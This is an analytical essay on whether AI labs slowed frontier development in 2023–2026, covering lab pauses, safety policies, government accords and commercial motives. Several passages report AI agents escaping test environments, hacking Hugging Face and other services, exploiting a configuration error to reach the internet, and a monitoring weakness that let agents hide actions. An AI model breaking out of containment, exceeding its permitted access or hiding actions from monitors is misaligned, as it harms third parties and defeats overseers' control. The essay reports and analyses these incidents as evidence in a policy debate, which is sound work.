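In the adjustable-speed model, too, safety progresses at a fixed speed *g* that firms don't affect. Real firms pay for much of this work themselves, and may respond to safer technology by going faster. Gan finds that making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if labs' speed stayed the same. But three competing labs would raise the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent. If every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety instead of a twentieth, the labs would put all the rest into capabilities and the risk would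 still be about 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4 per cent.

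## What developers and governments did, 2023–2026

Between 2023 and 2026, no common rule of the kind Gan describes limited how fast companies could develop AI, so any slowdown was voluntary. The first prominent call for a joint slowdown was the open letter that Musk signed in March 2023. Its signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted every lab to join a pause that outsiders could verify, and governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. No leading lab announced a pause. Within nine months, Anthropic released Claude 2, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, Google released its first Gemini models, and Musk's xAI released its chatbot Grok.

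Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the pause letter. Two months later they signed the statement on extinction, which did not call for a halt, so they could keep building without going back on it. The letter's failure is weak evidence about their incentives. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have ignored it, but so would a developer in a coordination game if it did not expect its rivals to agree, or a developer that thought, as Amodei did, that researchers would learn little from a pause.

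### Promises with conditions

In September 2023, when the proposed six-month pause would have ended, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as the first of its kind. The company promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The promise depended on the results of Anthropic's tests, regardless of what its rivals did. By early 2025, more than 16 companies had committed to their own safety plans.

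OpenAI had a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, and added a clause about rivals in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements, after confirming that the risk had changed and announcing the adjustment publicly. Under version 3.0 of its own policy, from February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

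Such conditions make more sense for some dangers than for others. If attackers can already use a rival's unsafe system to cause a disaster, a second one may add no risk, because they need only one. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, each careless developer adds to it. If each of two developers creates an independent 10 per cent risk of disaster, the total risk is 19 per cent. A developer that keeps its safeguards when its rival has none therefore still prevents an increase of nine percentage points.

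Anthropic held back a model while it was ahead of its competitors. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that governments should have the power to intervene when a company wants to deploy a dangerous system. He first called for slower development in September, after incidents over the summer.

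### The first pause at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, it announced that tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had taken no part in the July intrusion.

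OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Smaller training runs continued. The largest planned run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and four days later the company confirmed that Astra was its first model with critical cyber capabilities. It released Astra within the week but limited its most advanced cyber functions to selected testers.

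OpenAI did not estimate the cost of the delay, though it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring its models' behaviour takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI can therefore do about 17 per cent less of that work. This reduction is lasting, whereas the two-week delay was over by the time OpenAI announced it.

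OpenAI also reported some benefit from the pause. It gave models very hard tasks and set up decoy systems that they could attack instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and Astra's training also drew on alignment work that began long before the pause, so the result is not a measure of how much the two extra weeks achieved.

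Anthropic did not immediately follow. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Axios also reported, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's claim could still be true if those tests left out its usual safeguards.

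On 31 August, Anthropic said in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had found incidents of its own by then, so it may have paused for the same reason as OpenAI rather than because OpenAI had paused. Two firms that each react to an accident can look, from outside, much like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which slow down in response to each other.

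### Asking for a way to slow down together

By August, many employees of frontier AI companies wanted a joint mechanism for slowing development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which 1,224 of them signed. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone at once. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. They may have thought they were in a coordination game with no reliable way to see what the other players were doing, although people in a prisoner's dilemma would also want an enforceable agreement.

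Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says that two developments changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company could survive such a disaster and have to pay for it, so Miller's investors would care about it, even though they have no financial reason to care about extinction.

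Anthropic could take only the first of Amodei's three steps by itself. That step was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. The third was for those countries to seek an agreement with China. Anthropic took the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, but this did not slow research at either company.

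Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators can still make a later slowdown easier to sustain. OpenAI had already tried a version of this earlier in 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out a pilot review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

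Musk also endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model can prevent misuse by customers, but the July intrusion happened during testing, before any release. Withholding also makes progress harder for rivals to see, which makes racing in secret more tempting.

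Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Such delays would be enough if each company could make its own system safe and had no reason to hurry. They do not address the pressure that employees described in their letter, which is greatest for a company that delays while others continue.

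### The second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped, and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

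OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier, after an 11-day pause. During those 22 days, a rival that relied on OpenAI's announcements could have believed that training was still on hold. A company that wanted to pause only while OpenAI did would have needed better information. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to match the pause. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training.

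The same month, OpenAI abandoned the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). This is a clearer case of restraint than the two training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell, although no incident involving customers had forced it to. But the delay was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due.

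People at OpenAI and Anthropic discussed whether to keep future models inside the labs or stop training more advanced ones, according to an Axios investigation cited in Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Axios interviewed more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. They described unreleased models that were more capable than anything on the market but harder to control. Neither company had announced such a decision for its whole next generation of models, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risks.

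### What governments agreed to

President Trump rejected a slowdown. He replied to Amodei's essay that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A government would reason this way if it thought losing was the main danger. A week or two later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The companies joined voluntarily, and none of these measures limits how fast they may develop AI.

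The accord could still make it easier for a government to limit the speed of AI development later. Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to his earlier proposal for embedded evaluators. If auditors and evaluators are already inside each company, the government will not have to build a monitoring system first.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks that the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). A reporting channel may stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it cannot reveal whether the other side is secretly training a more powerful system, which a government would have to know before it agreed to hold back.

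Amodei welcomed the channel but also wanted the United States to keep its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that is well ahead can risk a pause, so controls that preserve its lead could help it slow down. But Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A policy that helps the leader slow down may therefore also give the laggard less reason to trust the leader.

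### Anthropic's delay and the search for a common limit

Most of the slowdowns at OpenAI followed an incident or a test result, but Amodei wrote that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment before training the next generation. Incidents may still have influenced that decision, because Amodei had urged every company to act as though the Hugging Face intrusion had been its own.

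Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has also moved sensitive models to isolated computing clusters, dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and paused the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse more reliably.

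How much the delay hurts Anthropic depends on the size of its lead. If the company is three months ahead and makes no progress for six weeks while its rivals carry on, it loses half its lead. If it is only a month ahead, it falls behind. So if Amodei is right about how close American companies are, Anthropic was taking a real commercial risk. But at the doubled speed that METR estimated, it would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before, even after losing six weeks.

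OpenAI's leaders proposed joint limits at about the same time. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested that developers commit to staying within agreed capability levels until they could better understand and monitor their models. Altman backed him, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), a Reuters report. A week later, on the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

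Pachocki wanted to base the first limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The figures in Exame, converted from logarithms, put GPT-3.5 at about 2.7 and GPT-4 at about 2.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Pachocki thought new capabilities might appear around 2, but he did not know which ones and did not propose 2 as the limit.

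An agreed number could reduce the kind of uncertainty that undermined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Developers could agree on a threshold lower than the real one, even without knowing where the real one lies, and punish anyone who passed it. The number would have to be hard to manipulate. Each lab trains on different data, and later training can make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining, so Pachocki wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements.

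As of late November, these were proposals, and no group of companies had announced an agreement on a limit. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which gathers hostile reactions to Amodei's essay. A Google executive had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Hassabis had supported Amodei's September call, but Google had little to gain by delaying its models before anyone else was required to do the same.

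### Releases and spending during the pauses

The companies kept releasing models while they paused other work. The table lists the main cases of restraint since September alongside releases from the same months.

| 2026 | Held back | Released or made more widely available |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI's frontier training, for 11 days; GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra; Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, which its prospectus says it has decided to delay | First Gemini 4 models |
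| November | The same pretraining run; general release of some newer Anthropic models | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol; Gemini 4 Neon |
| Early December | The same pretraining run | OpenAI's Astra models, to more developers and businesses |

The December change came through a deal with Grok Build, a coding tool owned by Musk's SpaceX. OpenAI had planned to cut off the tool's access because it was not confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The new agreement includes stronger protections but also gives more people access to the family of models whose capabilities had worried OpenAI in August.

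The November models do not prove that the pauses had no effect, because a release reflects how fast a company was working some months earlier. The length of the pauses measures their effect more directly. OpenAI's two training pauses totalled 25 days, about 16 per cent of the time from July to November. If all its work had stopped on those days, its average speed would have been 0.84 on Fudenberg and Koh's scale from 0 to 1. Much of the work continued, so the true figure is higher. Whether that counts as pacing depends on how fast safety work was advancing, which nobody has measured on the same scale.

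Spending shows even less sign of slowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon and Alphabet raised their planned spending further in July, the month of the Hugging Face intrusion.

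These sums are an imperfect measure of how fast the companies are developing more capable AI. The companies also use data centres to serve customers, and can use them for safety research or monitoring. They order much of the equipment long in advance, so a change of mind in August would take time to appear in the accounts. Still, growing capacity reduces the effect of a short delay. If computing power grew by 77 per cent a year, in line with this spending, a company that postponed a training run for six weeks would have about 7 per cent more computing power when the run began.

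### Other reasons to hold back

A company has reason to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers even if it does not fear extinction, because it may otherwise face lawsuits, lose customers or give governments grounds to regulate it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Much as an airline might ground its aircraft after an accident, it paused training twice, both times after intrusions or escapes, and resumed once it had strengthened its security.

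Fear of a larger catastrophe could still have made OpenAI more willing to pay for those repairs. After the July incident, OpenAI promised to slow or stop the development of any system it could not safeguard well enough, which goes beyond repairing a particular fault. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are good enough, and a company under pressure from a rival may set a lower standard.

Anthropic also had an ordinary business reason for its delay. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company said it had postponed pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, from theft. A thief could use stolen weights to cause a disaster or to compete with Anthropic, so the company would want to protect them even if it didn't expect a disaster. In his essay five weeks after the filing, Amodei also mentioned alignment.

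Critics again suspected that the warnings were good for business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can gain from a rule that keeps every firm in its current position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, raised the familiar objection that such rules would keep out new firms. Commercial advantage would explain why Anthropic wants a law, but not why it delayed its own training before any law required rivals to do the same.

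The stock market reaction is also inconclusive. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. Investors could also have read about the delay in October, before they bought the shares. Tech Trenches is generally scornful of Amodei's warnings but accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

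Reputation among employees may matter as much as reputation among investors. Amodei says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. If the effect is real, managers who do not fear a catastrophe could still adopt safety measures to keep their staff, provided enough of the staff fear one.

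These motives are easier to tell apart when caution brings no quick commercial reward. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if security and alignment are not good enough by January. The company has already sold its shares, and a longer delay would shrink its lead further, so an extension would be harder to explain as publicity. Starting on schedule would be weaker evidence of its motives, because the security and alignment work might have been finished on time.
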